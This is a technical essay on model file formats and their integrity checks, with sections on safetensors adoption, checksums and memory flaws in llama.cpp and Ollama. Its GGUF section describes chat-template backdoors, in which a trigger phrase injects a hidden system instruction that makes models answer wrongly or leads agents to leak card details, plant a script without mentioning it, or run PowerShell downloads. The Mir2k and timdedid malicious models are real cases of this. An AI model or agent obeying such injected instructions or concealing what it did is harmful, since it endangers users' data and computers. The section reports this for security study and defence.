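mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) proposes a modified format that starts with magic bytes and a version and puts the header at the end. This would also let a program add a tensor without rewriting the whole file. The author insists that "all self-respecting file formats need versioning". Existing safetensors readers could not open such files, however.

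The lack of a marker makes safetensors files harder to identify. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) needed to sort thousands of model files by format for *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. They could recognize NumPy and HDF5 files from their opening bytes, but for safetensors they had to read the first eight bytes as a length and test whether that many of the following bytes were valid JSON. A developer also asked the project to register an official type name that web software could use for safetensors files. Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/safetensors issues and pull requests* lists the request as closed and labeled "stale", which suggests nobody pursued it.

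The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, the only fixed byte in the format, but the official library does not enforce this. An older version of the code on docs.rs checked for the brace. In version 0.7.0, the check is disabled, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, a much earlier release. The library therefore accepts headers that start with spaces. The gap is minor because the header must still be valid JSON, but parsers that follow the specification strictly might reject files that the official library opens.

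### How publishers adopted safetensors

Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that existed before safetensors and were still receiving updates in 2024. A contributor to the safetensors project added the first safetensors files six days after the format's release. Most owners took much longer and relied on Hugging Face's conversion tool. The tool reads a PyTorch file, writes a safetensors copy and sends the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. These pull requests accounted for 95.7% of the 418 updates that added safetensors files.

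Casey and colleagues found that 394 of the repositories that gained a safetensors file, or 98.7%, still had their PyTorch files. Some owners may have kept them to support older software, but the way the tool works could explain much of this. Its pull request adds a safetensors file without removing the PyTorch one, so an owner who accepts it and does nothing more ends up with both.

The old pickle file remains a risk for anyone whose software loads it. The safetensors format also doesn't link the two copies, so an attacker who gained access to a repository could replace only the pickle file. People who loaded the safetensors copy would notice nothing wrong.

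Of all the tool's pull requests, about 43,600, owners had accepted only 13.9%, and 83.5% were still open. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the format or the tool. But anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many of these pull requests probably went to owners who had never asked for one or had abandoned the project. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

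Some developers reported converted files that would not load, or models that performed worse than before. Casey and colleagues worry that the format may affect the integrity of the weights. That seems unlikely, since safetensors stores the numbers as they are, but a converter can easily make mistakes. In PyTorch, for instance, two parts of a model can share the same block of numbers. To protect the computer's memory, safetensors does not let two tensors use the same bytes. A converter therefore has to store the numbers twice or drop one of the names, and the program that loads the model has to make the two parts share the numbers again.

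Speed may have persuaded more people to adopt safetensors than security did. EleutherAI described loading as around 100 times faster on a CPU, and one developer in the study told another that safetensors was more about faster loading than precaution. This could be a useful lesson for anyone promoting a safer format, although a single comment is weak evidence of what most developers thought.

### Converting files from strangers

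Converting a pickle file to safetensors produces a file that cannot run code, but the converter has to open the pickle first. The script that Trail of Bits examined opened the pickle with PyTorch's `torch.load` and did not turn on restricted loading, so a malicious file could run code on the computer doing the conversion. The documentation at the time described the resulting file as safe and did not mention this danger.

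The auditors warned that if Hugging Face used the script to convert uploaded models on its own systems, an attacker could upload a malicious model and run code there. They did not know whether Hugging Face used the script this way. Hugging Face responded by adding the warning and confirmation step but kept the script. A warning helps people who run the script by hand but does little to protect a service that converts files automatically.

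In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's public conversion service in much this way. According to Casey and colleagues, the attack exploited the service's use of `torch.load`. An attacker who controlled the service could have altered other people's models during conversion and still produced valid safetensors files. Casey and colleagues think Hugging Face released a safer version of the tool the following month. They infer this from a jump in activity on March 27, when repositories in their sample accepted 131 conversions, but found no direct evidence for it.

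Restricted loading, the default since PyTorch 2.6, reduces the risk that a checkpoint will run malicious code during conversion, provided the converter leaves it on. But some old checkpoints load only with the restriction off, and their owners have the most to gain from conversion. The safest approach is to convert these checkpoints on an isolated computer that holds nothing valuable.

### Defaults and the move to the PyTorch Foundation

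Python's `torch.save` still writes pickle by default. Safetensors could not simply replace pickle, because `torch.save` accepts almost any Python object and safetensors stores only tensors and text metadata. For the R version of PyTorch, however, Posit (2023) announced that the equivalent function, `torch_save`, would write valid safetensors files from the next release.

In 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library already preferred safetensors files if the user had the safetensors library installed. The developers planned to install that library with Transformers and, a few months later, to save new models as safetensors by default. According to EleutherAI, they wanted to wait until enough users of older Transformers versions had the library needed to open the new files. Compatibility delayed this default, as it had PyTorch's, but the planned wait was much shorter.

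The switch seems to have happened around the end of 2023. In the repositories that Casey and colleagues studied, most safetensors files that did not come from the conversion tool appeared after November of that year. By 2026, Hugging Face was describing safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site, though the site still accepts pickle.

Hugging Face has also given up sole control of the format. PyTorch's *Safetensors* records that the company contributed the project to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. The project is now part of the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation holds the trademark and the code repository, but two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. The project has published rules for how outside contributors can become maintainers.

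The file format did not change with the move, and Hugging Face told users to expect no breaking changes. The safetensors developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use the format for saving models. If that happens, the most common way to save a model could stop producing pickle files. The published plans also include loading tensors directly onto GPUs and better support for compressed number types, but they do not mention a checksum, an identifying marker or a version number.

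## GGUF metadata, chat templates and unread bytes

A safetensors file holds only weights and brief metadata, so a language model in that format usually comes with several other files for its settings and vocabulary. GGUF puts all of this in one file, along with a small program called the chat template, which formats every conversation before it reaches the model. An attacker can change the template to give the model hidden instructions, or store a malicious program after the weights, in bytes that the loading software doesn't read.

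### What a GGUF file contains

The developers of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, introduced GGUF in August 2023. The British National Archives' file format register entry, *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, describes its purpose as loading and running models efficiently on consumer hardware. Most people use it for quantized models, because the original weights often need more memory than a personal computer has. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF made up roughly 89.5% of the quantized models on the site.

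Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, divides a file into five parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters `GGUF`, a version number, and the number of tensors and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named values, such as the architecture, the vocabulary and the chat template |
| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and offset |
| Padding | Zeros that fill the space before the weights |
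| Weights | The tensors' numbers |

A tensor's offset is its distance from the start of the weights. It must be a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value. Alignment allows memory mapping, in which a program uses the file straight from disk. The specification defines no checksum, signature or field for the file's total length.

### From GGML to GGUF

Three formats preceded GGUF. The original, GGML, had no version number. GGMF added one, and GGJT aligned the tensors for memory mapping. Later versions of GGJT quantized weights differently, which made them incompatible with earlier ones.

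All three formats stored a model's settings as a list of values without names, so programs identified each value by its position. Developers could add a setting only at the end of the list. A program written for the longer list would misread an old file, taking the start of the vocabulary for the missing setting, and could not reliably detect the error. Developers sometimes avoided this by packing two settings into one number, but not every program could unpack them.

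GGUF gives each metadata entry a name and a type. A program looks up the names it uses and skips the rest, using each entry's type and length to find the next one. Developers can therefore add metadata without breaking old software. They change the version number only when the file's structure changes, as in version 2, which allowed for larger models. Old software still cannot run a model whose architecture or quantization type it does not support.

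According to the specification, the developers did not adopt another format because the others needed extra software, had little support for 4-bit weights or could not include the vocabulary. In a GitHub discussion of the fragmented GGML formats, one developer considered safetensors basically acceptable but thought its lack of an identifying marker was odd. GGUF has both the marker and the version number that Trail of Bits recommended for safetensors.

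Compatibility shaped GGUF more than it shaped most formats, and the resulting design has security drawbacks. Programs have to accept metadata that they don't understand. They also depend on lengths and sizes that the file's author chose, including the alignment, which helps determine where the weights start. Because the chat template is in the same file as the weights, anyone who republishes a model can change how it behaves without changing the weights.

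### How a chat template can add instructions

A conversational language model reads one sequence of text, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* gives examples of how the markers differ between model families. A model performs worse with the wrong markers, and the chat template inserts the right ones. Almost every GGUF model has a template, according to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*.

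GGUF templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text operations. Models need these features to use tools or turn a reasoning mode on and off, for example. Fogel and colleagues argue against restricting what templates can do because restrictions would break legitimate models.

In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, let malicious templates execute commands on the user's computer. The library ran templates without isolating them from the rest of Python. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72. A later survey of more than 130,000 templates, published with the template-checking tool Canary, found 20 with code for this kind of attack and four others that had no such code but manipulated the model's output.

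An attack on the model needs no software flaw, because adding text to a conversation is a template's normal job. The attacker adds a condition that looks for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. If the phrase is there, the template puts an extra instruction at the start of the text, ahead of any instructions from whoever runs the model. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation and *p* the hidden instruction, the altered template produces:

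- *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the latest user message contains the trigger
- *T*(*m*), if it does not

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. The chat window shows only the user's messages and the model's replies, so the user never sees the extra instruction. The model treats it as a system instruction, which models are trained to give the most weight.

Users often get their templates from strangers, since third parties make most of the quantized files that people download.

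### Tests with and without the trigger

Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original template and an altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase, which let them separate the effect of the hidden instruction from that of the phrase itself.

In one test, the models answered factual questions, 500 for each combination. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, the trigger asked for references, and the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address that the attacker had chosen. The averages across models were:

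| Measure | Original template, no trigger | Altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Replies with the address in plain view | 0% | About 90% |
| Replies with the address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with the address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers could be hard to spot. One model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become. It correctly answered a priest when it used the original template, but answered a doctor when the template contained the hidden instruction.

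The altered template had little effect without the trigger because it is designed to produce exactly the same text as the original in that case. The other results mainly measure how faithfully models follow system instructions. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but they acknowledge that their study does not establish a causal link.

They also compared four programs that run models. Results in Ollama, vLLM and SGLang differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. The comparison covered only three of the 18 models, but the finding is plausible because each program runs the same template before the conversation reaches the model.

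### Hidden instructions for agents

The danger is greater when a model acts as an agent with tools such as a web browser or command line. Fogel and colleagues ran a shopping agent on a model whose altered template checked for the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on an ordinary checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in the three trials that never reached the checkout.

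The trigger for a programming agent was "make it production ready", a request developers might well make. The agent did the work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script into the web application it was building. It did not mention the script in its explanation.

Besides these small demonstrations, Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two standard sets of agent tasks, with 3,868 runs. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 60.9% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 19.2%, because it often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it refused. On Agent Security Bench, the rate for Mistral-8B was 83%.

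The paper's abstract describes the attack as bypassing every defense tested, which is slightly too strong. One defense cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. The other defenses had almost no effect. They were designed for malicious text that arrives in messages, web pages or tool descriptions, whereas the altered template presents its text as a system instruction.

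Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warnings. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

Users can compare a model's template with the one its original developer published. This would expose a hidden condition but also flag every legitimate change, such as a company's own safety instructions. A scanner could instead look for templates that check the user's words and then add a system instruction, although an attacker could disguise the trigger by encoding it.

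### The Mir2k and timdedid models

Attackers used altered templates on Hugging Face in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26 and found five malicious models. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads between them. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid:

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
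|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by November 27 | 1,946 | 482 |
| Windows program inside the file | Yes | No |
| Trigger | None, so it affected every reply | "What is" in the user's message |
| Who had to run the command | The user | An AI agent |

The Mir2k models carried an 11.47-megabyte program called ollie after their last tensor. Once it runs, the program gives the attacker remote control of the computer, steals saved browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

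The attacker tried to hide the program from scanners. In one model, they put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would find nothing. In the other, they compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognize a Windows program.

The program could not start by itself, and the first versions of the models had ordinary templates. On November 26, the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. If the user copied the command into PowerShell, the command found the model file on the disk, extracted the program and started it.

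Reports differ on when the attack began. ThreatRoundup reports that the account created its repositories on November 22, while Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which summarizes a Japanese news report, dates the two models to November 14 and 16. Both report that the files contained the program from the first upload.

The timdedid models used the method that Fogel and colleagues had tested on agents. When a message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün did not recover the program that the script was meant to install, so its purpose is unknown.

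Neither attack relied on a flaw in the software that runs templates. C++ programs such as llama.cpp use a restricted template engine that does not use Python, so the 2024 templates that ran commands would fail there. The templates in these two attacks only added text, which that restriction would not prevent. The same method could work with safetensors models, which usually keep their templates in a separate file.

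### Downloads and removal

The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below 2,428. The title of Düzgün's report calls the people who downloaded the models victims, though the text is worded more carefully. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so one person can account for several. Loading a model did not infect anyone. A Mir2k user had to run the command, and a timdedid user had to have given an agent access to PowerShell. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 had the hidden program but not the template that prompted users to start it.

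The models were still online on November 27. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face removed all five on November 29, after downloads had reached 2,807. The removal date is plausible, but a second source would strengthen it because the article incorrectly describes the early Mir2k files as completely clean. The 379 downloads after Düzgün's count are the most likely to include the new Mir2k templates, though some may have come from researchers.

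### Why the extra bytes go unnoticed

A GGUF reader finds each tensor from its offset and size, so it doesn't need to read past the last tensor. Suppose the weights begin 1,024 bytes into a file, and the last tensor has an offset of 64 and a size of 100 bytes. The model's data then ends at 1,024 + 64 + 100 = 1,188 bytes. If the file is 2,000 bytes long, the reader never reads the last 812 bytes. The safetensors loader would reject such a file under its rule against trailing data.

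The GGUF specification gives no reason for lacking a similar rule. Speed is an unlikely reason, since a program can get a file's length from the operating system without reading the contents. Compatibility is not a strong reason either. A strict reader would have to allow for padding after the last tensor, up to 31 bytes at the default alignment. It would also reject files to which another program had added data, but the specification does not provide for such data. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a file without the extra bytes and leave the weights unchanged, so the model does not need them.

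Strict checking would have stopped the Mir2k files from loading, but an attacker could probably put a program in a metadata entry with an invented name instead, because GGUF readers skip entries they do not recognize. Rejecting all unknown entries would prevent this, but old software would then fail to load files with newer kinds of metadata, which is the problem GGUF was designed to solve.

### Memory flaws in llama.cpp

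A GGUF file can also be dangerous when it contains less data than it declares, or when its sizes are large enough to cause integer overflow in the program reading it. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, where a program that miscalculates a size can read or write outside the memory it has reserved. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to run code.

Most of the recent flaws involve integer overflow. A 64-bit number can hold values only up to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, and a larger result wraps around to a smaller one. If a tensor's dimensions imply a size of 2<sup>64</sup> + 4,000,000 bytes, a calculation that doesn't check for overflow gives 4,000,000. The program then reserves about four megabytes but later treats the tensor as if it were far larger.

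Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes almost exactly this error. The function that calculates a tensor's size could return four megabytes for a tensor that should have taken exabytes, letting the file pass llama.cpp's memory checks. The developers fixed it in build b7824.

Another overflow took two attempts to fix. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (July 2025) rates a flaw in the function that opens GGUF files at 8.9 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* records that the first fix missed some parts of the same source file. An attacker could still make llama.cpp reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. Build b8146 fixed the remaining flaw.

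oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to a public mailing list in May, reported six more problems in llama.cpp's GGUF readers. In the most serious one, the C++ reader checks that the alignment value is a power of two but sets no upper limit, so on a 32-bit computer a huge value can overflow and send the reader to the wrong place in the file. The Python reader also accepts tensors with up to about 4 billion dimensions, while the C++ reader limits them to four.

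The advisory deserves some caution. Its anonymous sender published it on the day of the discovery, leaving the developers no time to respond. The sender also assigned the "critical" rating, and most current computers are 64-bit. But the missing limit in the Python reader is a familiar mistake, because two programs that read the same format need the same checks, as the Keras developers found with their two loaders.

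### A memory leak in Ollama

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a flaw that let an attacker steal data from a server by sending it a GGUF file. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), from the security company that discovered it, describes an attack in three requests:

1. The attacker uploads a GGUF file that declares a much larger tensor than it contains.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from the file. While quantizing the tensor, Ollama reads past the end of the real data and copies whatever is next in memory into the new model.
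3. The attacker tells Ollama to send the new model to a server that the attacker controls.

The copied memory could include passwords for other services, system instructions and other users' conversations. Ollama is mostly written in Go, which normally prevents such errors, but The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) explains that this part used a feature that bypasses Go's protections. The fix, in version 0.17.1, compares the tensor's declared size with the data actually present.

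Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Ollama requires no password by default, so an attacker needed no account. Cyera also says Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default, but that does not seem true of every version, since The Hacker News says the Windows program listens only on the user's own machine. According to @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026), people often open Ollama to the network when they run it in containers or share it between several users.

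*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fix to February 25, 2026, nearly ten weeks before Cyera's announcement on May 5. @IT reports that Ollama did not present the release as a security update. The flaw also had no public vulnerability number for months, so automatic scanners could not warn administrators about it.

### Integrity checks in llama.cpp and Ollama

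llama.cpp can check a model's weights while loading it, but the option, `--check-tensors`, is off by default. Debian's copy of the manual describes it as a search for invalid values. It can catch some kinds of damage, but it would miss a flipped sign like the one in the safetensors example.

llama.cpp's developers left the check off by default when they introduced it, according to the commit message *add basic tensor data validation function*. It always runs when llama.cpp quantizes a model. The message doesn't explain the difference, but speed is a likely reason. Aspose's *CheckTensors*, which documents the same option in another product, estimates that the check adds 10 to 30 seconds to the startup of a model with 7 billion parameters. A person quantizes a model once but may load it every day. Compatibility would not explain the default, since an undamaged old file should pass the check.

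A separate tool, *llama-gguf-hash*, can compute hashes of a model's tensors and compare them with a saved list. Its default is XXH64, which serves only as a checksum, but users can choose SHA-256. With either hash, the tool covers only the tensors, so that people can update a file's metadata without changing the result. A malicious template or a program placed after the last tensor would therefore pass the check. A SHA-256 hash of the whole file would cover both, if the user had a trustworthy value to compare it with.

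Ollama identifies uploaded files by their SHA-256 hashes, as the first request in Cyera's attack shows. It stores a model as several parts, including its templates, so hashing every part would cover the templates as well as the weights. The hashes did not prevent the memory leak, because the attacker had made the file.

Users of llama.cpp can also use the `--chat-template-file` option, which ThreatRoundup recommends, to load a template from a separate file instead of the model file's built-in one. This bypasses any hidden instructions in the original template, provided the replacement comes from a source the user trusts.

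## Checksums in PyTorch, TensorFlow, HDF5 and ONNX files

A safetensors file has no checksum, and llama.cpp checks a model's weights only if the user asks. PyTorch checkpoints contain checksums, but `torch.load` has ignored them since 2020. The documented reason is a suspected bug, not compatibility with old files.

Other formats differ in what they store and in whether the loader uses it:

| Format | Checksum or hash for the weights | Written by default | Compared on loading |
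|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoint | CRC-32 of each file in the archive | Yes | No |
| TensorFlow checkpoint | CRC-32C of each tensor | Yes | Yes |
| HDF5 | Fletcher-32 of each block of data | No | Yes, if present |
| ONNX external data | SHA-1 of the whole data file | No | Apparently not |

### How CRC-32 works

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number and divides it by a fixed number called the generator. The remainder is the checksum. Each step of the division uses XOR instead of subtraction. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

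A version with a three-bit checksum is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the generator is 1011 and the data is 1101. The calculation adds three zeros to the data and then applies the generator wherever the leftmost remaining 1 is:

1. 1101000 becomes 0110000.
2. 0110000 becomes 0011100.
3. 0011100 becomes 0001010.
4. 0001010 becomes 0000001.

In 1101001, the first four digits are the data and the last three, 001, are the checksum. If a disk fault changes the data to 0101, the recalculated checksum is 100, and the mismatch reveals the damage. But the data 0110 also has the checksum 001, so a fault that changed 1101 to 0110 would go unnoticed. There are 16 possible four-bit messages and only eight checksums, so each checksum belongs to two messages.

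CRC-32 uses a 33-bit generator, gives a 32-bit remainder, and inverts some bits at the start and end. There are 2<sup>32</sup> possible checksums, or about 4.3 billion, so if damage effectively replaces the data with random bits, the old checksum will still match about once in 4.3 billion cases. Someone who loaded a million files damaged this way would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of missing at least one.

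CRC-32 is even more reliable for small faults, because it always detects a single flipped bit or any run of damage up to 32 bits long. It would therefore catch the flipped sign bit that turned 1.0 into −1.0 in the safetensors example.

Programs usually compute CRC-32 one byte at a time instead of one bit at a time. For example, PyTorch uses a small ZIP library called miniz, and the copy hosted by Apache keeps a running 32-bit value and a table of 256 precomputed numbers. For each byte of data, the code combines the byte with the last eight bits of the running value, looks up the result in the table, and uses the entry to update the running value. This takes very little work per byte, which is one reason CRC-32 is so common.

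### Why CRC-32 does not stop an attacker

An attacker who changes the weights can recompute a CRC-32 like any other checksum, because the CRC-32 generator polynomial and lookup table are public and the calculation uses no secret key.

Keeping the original CRC-32 somewhere safe would not help much either. Flipping a given bit in a file always flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the data is, so an attacker who changes the file can work out which other bits to flip to restore the original checksum. In a model with 32-bit weights, those could be the lowest bits of a few dozen weights. Flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by roughly one part in ten million, which would probably have no visible effect on the model. No one knows a practical way to make a changed file match its original SHA-256 hash.

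### PyTorch writes checksums but does not check them

According to PyTorch's documentation, `torch.save` by default writes a CRC-32 checksum for each file in its ZIP archive. The checksums therefore cover both the weights and the pickled object.

In 2020, the PyTorch developer davidriazati turned off the CRC check on reading. According to *Fix some bugs with zipfile serialization*, miniz had reported that a file's CRC was wrong, but `zipinfo` and `unzip` found nothing wrong with the file. The developer gave this explanation in parentheses in a list of other changes and did not identify the cause.

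The evidence for a false alarm in miniz is weak, though that is the obvious interpretation. The `unzip` result is more informative than the `zipinfo` result, because `unzip` compares checksums while `zipinfo` mainly lists an archive's contents. But the `unzip` result shows only that the file on disk was sound. PyTorch might have copied the data into memory incorrectly, in which case the errors miniz reported would have been correct. The same commit changed how PyTorch copies data from a buffer, though nothing in the commit message connects that change to the CRC errors.

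The check was probably not disabled for compatibility with old files, which davidriazati did not mention as a reason. The commit was part of a series of changes that ended by making ZIP the default format for `torch.save`, so most PyTorch users did not yet have ZIP checkpoints.

PyTorch still did not compare checksums when loading files in 2026. A compile-time setting removes the comparison from the library, so users cannot turn it back on when they load a file. The setting appears in a January 2026 build log in *python-pytorch-cuda12.9 build error* (skualos, 2026), a request for help with an unrelated problem. An older forum thread, *Build torch from source failed*, shows the compiler applying the setting to miniz itself. According to PyTorch's May 2026 documentation, `torch.load` can open files whose checksums are missing or wrong, which would be impossible if it compared them.

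### What PyTorch still notices

If the sign error from the safetensors example occurred in a PyTorch checkpoint, `torch.load` would return −1.0 without a warning. The file's CRC-32 would no longer match the data, so an ordinary ZIP program could detect the damage, but PyTorch would not. PyTorch also stores its archives uncompressed, so changed numbers load as different numbers, whereas damaged compressed data often fails to unpack.

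A download that stops early usually causes an error, because a ZIP archive keeps its list of contents at the end. Debian's *inline_container.cc*, a copy of the code that reads and writes these archives in PyTorch 2.6, also checks the format version and the size of each record. The code can read large records in several threads. It then checks that each thread read the expected number of bytes, but does not check their values.

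The same code creates an identifier for each checkpoint from the names of its records and their CRC-32 values. According to a code comment, this gives each file a distinctive identifier without much extra computation. When PyTorch opens the checkpoint, it reads the identifier and passes it to a usage log. It does not recalculate the identifier, although doing so would reveal most accidental damage.

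### Could PyTorch turn the check back on?

PyTorch's developers would first need to find out whether the original error came from miniz or from PyTorch's own code. If it was a bug in either, someone may have fixed it since 2020, and the check might now work without further changes.

PyTorch now lets users skip the CRC-32 calculation when they save a checkpoint. A patch published by PantherX, a Linux distribution, shows the switch that PyTorch added to miniz for this purpose. According to the documentation, other programs may fail to unzip the resulting files. `torch.load` would also fail on them if it started comparing checksums, which is a small obstacle to adding that check. It could avoid this by checking only files that a new version of PyTorch had marked as having valid checksums.

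Calculating CRC-32 for a ten-gigabyte checkpoint would probably add a few seconds on a modern processor. That is a small delay when PyTorch reads the whole file anyway, as it does by default. But `torch.load` can also memory-map a file to avoid reading it all at the start, and checking every record would force it to do so. PyTorch could leave the check off for memory-mapped files and turn it on for all others.

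### TensorFlow checks each tensor as it loads

A TensorFlow checkpoint has an index file and one or more data files. For each tensor, the index records a name, a data type, a shape, the position of the numbers in the data file and a CRC-32C checksum. CRC-32C works like CRC-32 but uses a different generator polynomial, and many processors have an instruction for calculating it.

When TensorFlow loads a tensor, it calculates a checksum of the numbers it has read and compares it with the one in the index. If they differ, loading stops with a data-loss error. This check is on by default.

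TensorFlow stores a separate checksum for each tensor, so it can check one tensor without reading the others. This also makes speed a weaker justification for PyTorch not using its checksums, since both frameworks handle files of similar sizes.

Before TensorFlow stores a CRC-32C checksum in the index, it masks the value by rotating its bits and adding a constant. Masking avoids problems that can arise when a program calculates the CRC of data that already contains CRCs. It does not stop an attacker from replacing the checksum, because the constant is in TensorFlow's public source code and the attacker can use it to mask a new one.

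SavedModel stores its weights in the same way, but keeps the computation graph in a separate file. The tensor checksums do not cover that graph, so they would not detect damage to it or deliberate changes like the backdoor in *ShadowLogic*.

### HDF5 protects the description more than the data

HDF5 has one kind of checksum for metadata, such as the names, shapes and positions of the arrays in a file, and another, called Fletcher-32, for the numbers in those arrays.

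HDF5 1.8, released in 2008, introduced metadata checksums as part of its newer file structures. For well over a decade afterward, the library normally still wrote the oldest structures that could hold the user's data, which have no checksums. It did this so that programs built with older versions of HDF5 could read the files.

HDF5 2.0, released in late 2025, appears to have changed this by making the 1.8 structures the default minimum. Files written with that default have metadata checksums. Library versions from before 2008 cannot read these files, but that seems a minor drawback 17 years later.

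The change may not reach Keras users right away. Keras writes HDF5 files through h5py, a Python library that has traditionally set HDF5 explicitly to use the oldest structures. If h5py continues to do so, a new version of HDF5 will not change the files Keras writes.

Metadata checksums would protect only a tiny part of a model. The names and shapes might take up a few hundred kilobytes in a file with several gigabytes of weights, so random damage would almost always hit the weights. Fletcher-32 can detect that damage, but users have to turn it on for each array, and it works only if HDF5 stores the array in separate blocks called chunks. Keras does not appear to use it when saving weights. HDF5 has supported Fletcher-32 since before version 1.8, so compatibility would not explain its omission.

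The newer `.keras` format gets some protection from its ZIP container. Python's standard ZIP module checks a file's CRC-32 when it reads the file from beginning to end. Recent versions of Keras normally read the HDF5 weights this way, so they should detect damage that the HDF5 file alone would not reveal. PyTorch also uses a ZIP container but lacks this protection, because it reads the archive with its own modified library.

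### ONNX has a field that loaders ignore

ONNX can store a model's weights in a separate file. Large models need this because the main file's encoding is limited to two gigabytes. In the main file, the entry for each tensor gives the location of the data file and can also give the tensor's position, its length and a checksum.

When an ONNX model stores its weights in a separate file, it can include an optional checksum, which is the SHA-1 hash of that whole file rather than of a single tensor. The standard ONNX tool for moving weights into a separate file does not fill in the checksum by default. If another program adds it, it seems to have no effect on loading. Both the ONNX Python library and ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, have read the field without comparing it with the data.

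Simplicity and speed are more likely explanations than compatibility. The checksum field is already part of the format, and a loader could check it when present and accept files without it. But a program that wanted only one tensor would have to read the entire data file to calculate the hash. TensorFlow avoids this problem by storing a separate checksum for each tensor.

The SHA-1 field could be more useful against attackers than a CRC-32. If a user knows that the main file is genuine, for example because the publisher signed it, the hash in that file could show whether someone has replaced the weights, but only if the loader checks it. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher could in principle prepare harmless and harmful weights that share one. An outsider still has no practical way to match the hash of someone else's file.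 SHA-256 would be a better choice for a new format.

### The short hash in Stable Diffusion's web interface

A hash can also fail because it covers too little of a file. The web interface that the developer AUTOMATIC1111 released for Stable Diffusion in 2022 gave each model a short identifier and saved it with the images the model produced. People used the identifier to find out which model had made an image, and sometimes to check that they had downloaded the right file.

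The web interface calculated the identifier in three steps:

1. It skipped the first 1,048,576 bytes of the file.
2. It read the next 65,536 bytes and calculated their SHA-256 hash.
3. It kept the first eight of the hash's 64 hexadecimal digits.

A typical Stable Diffusion checkpoint was about 4.27 gigabytes, so the calculation used less than 0.002% of it. Changes outside that window did not change the identifier. An attacker could replace almost all the weights, or add malicious pickle instructions elsewhere in the file, without having to break SHA-256.

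Harmless models could share an identifier for the same reason. People often fine-tune only part of a model or combine parts of several models, and if the numbers in the window stayed the same, the new model had the same identifier as the old one. Files shorter than the skipped section also shared a single identifier because they had nothing in the window, but real image models are far larger than that.

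Keeping only eight digits caused a separate problem. Each hexadecimal digit holds four bits, so there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible identifiers. With *n* unrelated files and *N* possible identifiers, the chance that at least two files match is approximately:

1 − e<sup>−*n*²/(2*N*)</sup>

The chance that at least two files share an identifier is about 1.2% for 10,000 files and reaches 50% at about 77,000. It rises quickly because every file can match any of the others, and 77,000 files form nearly three billion pairs. The calculation assumes that the identifiers behave like random numbers, so it leaves out the extra matches between related models.

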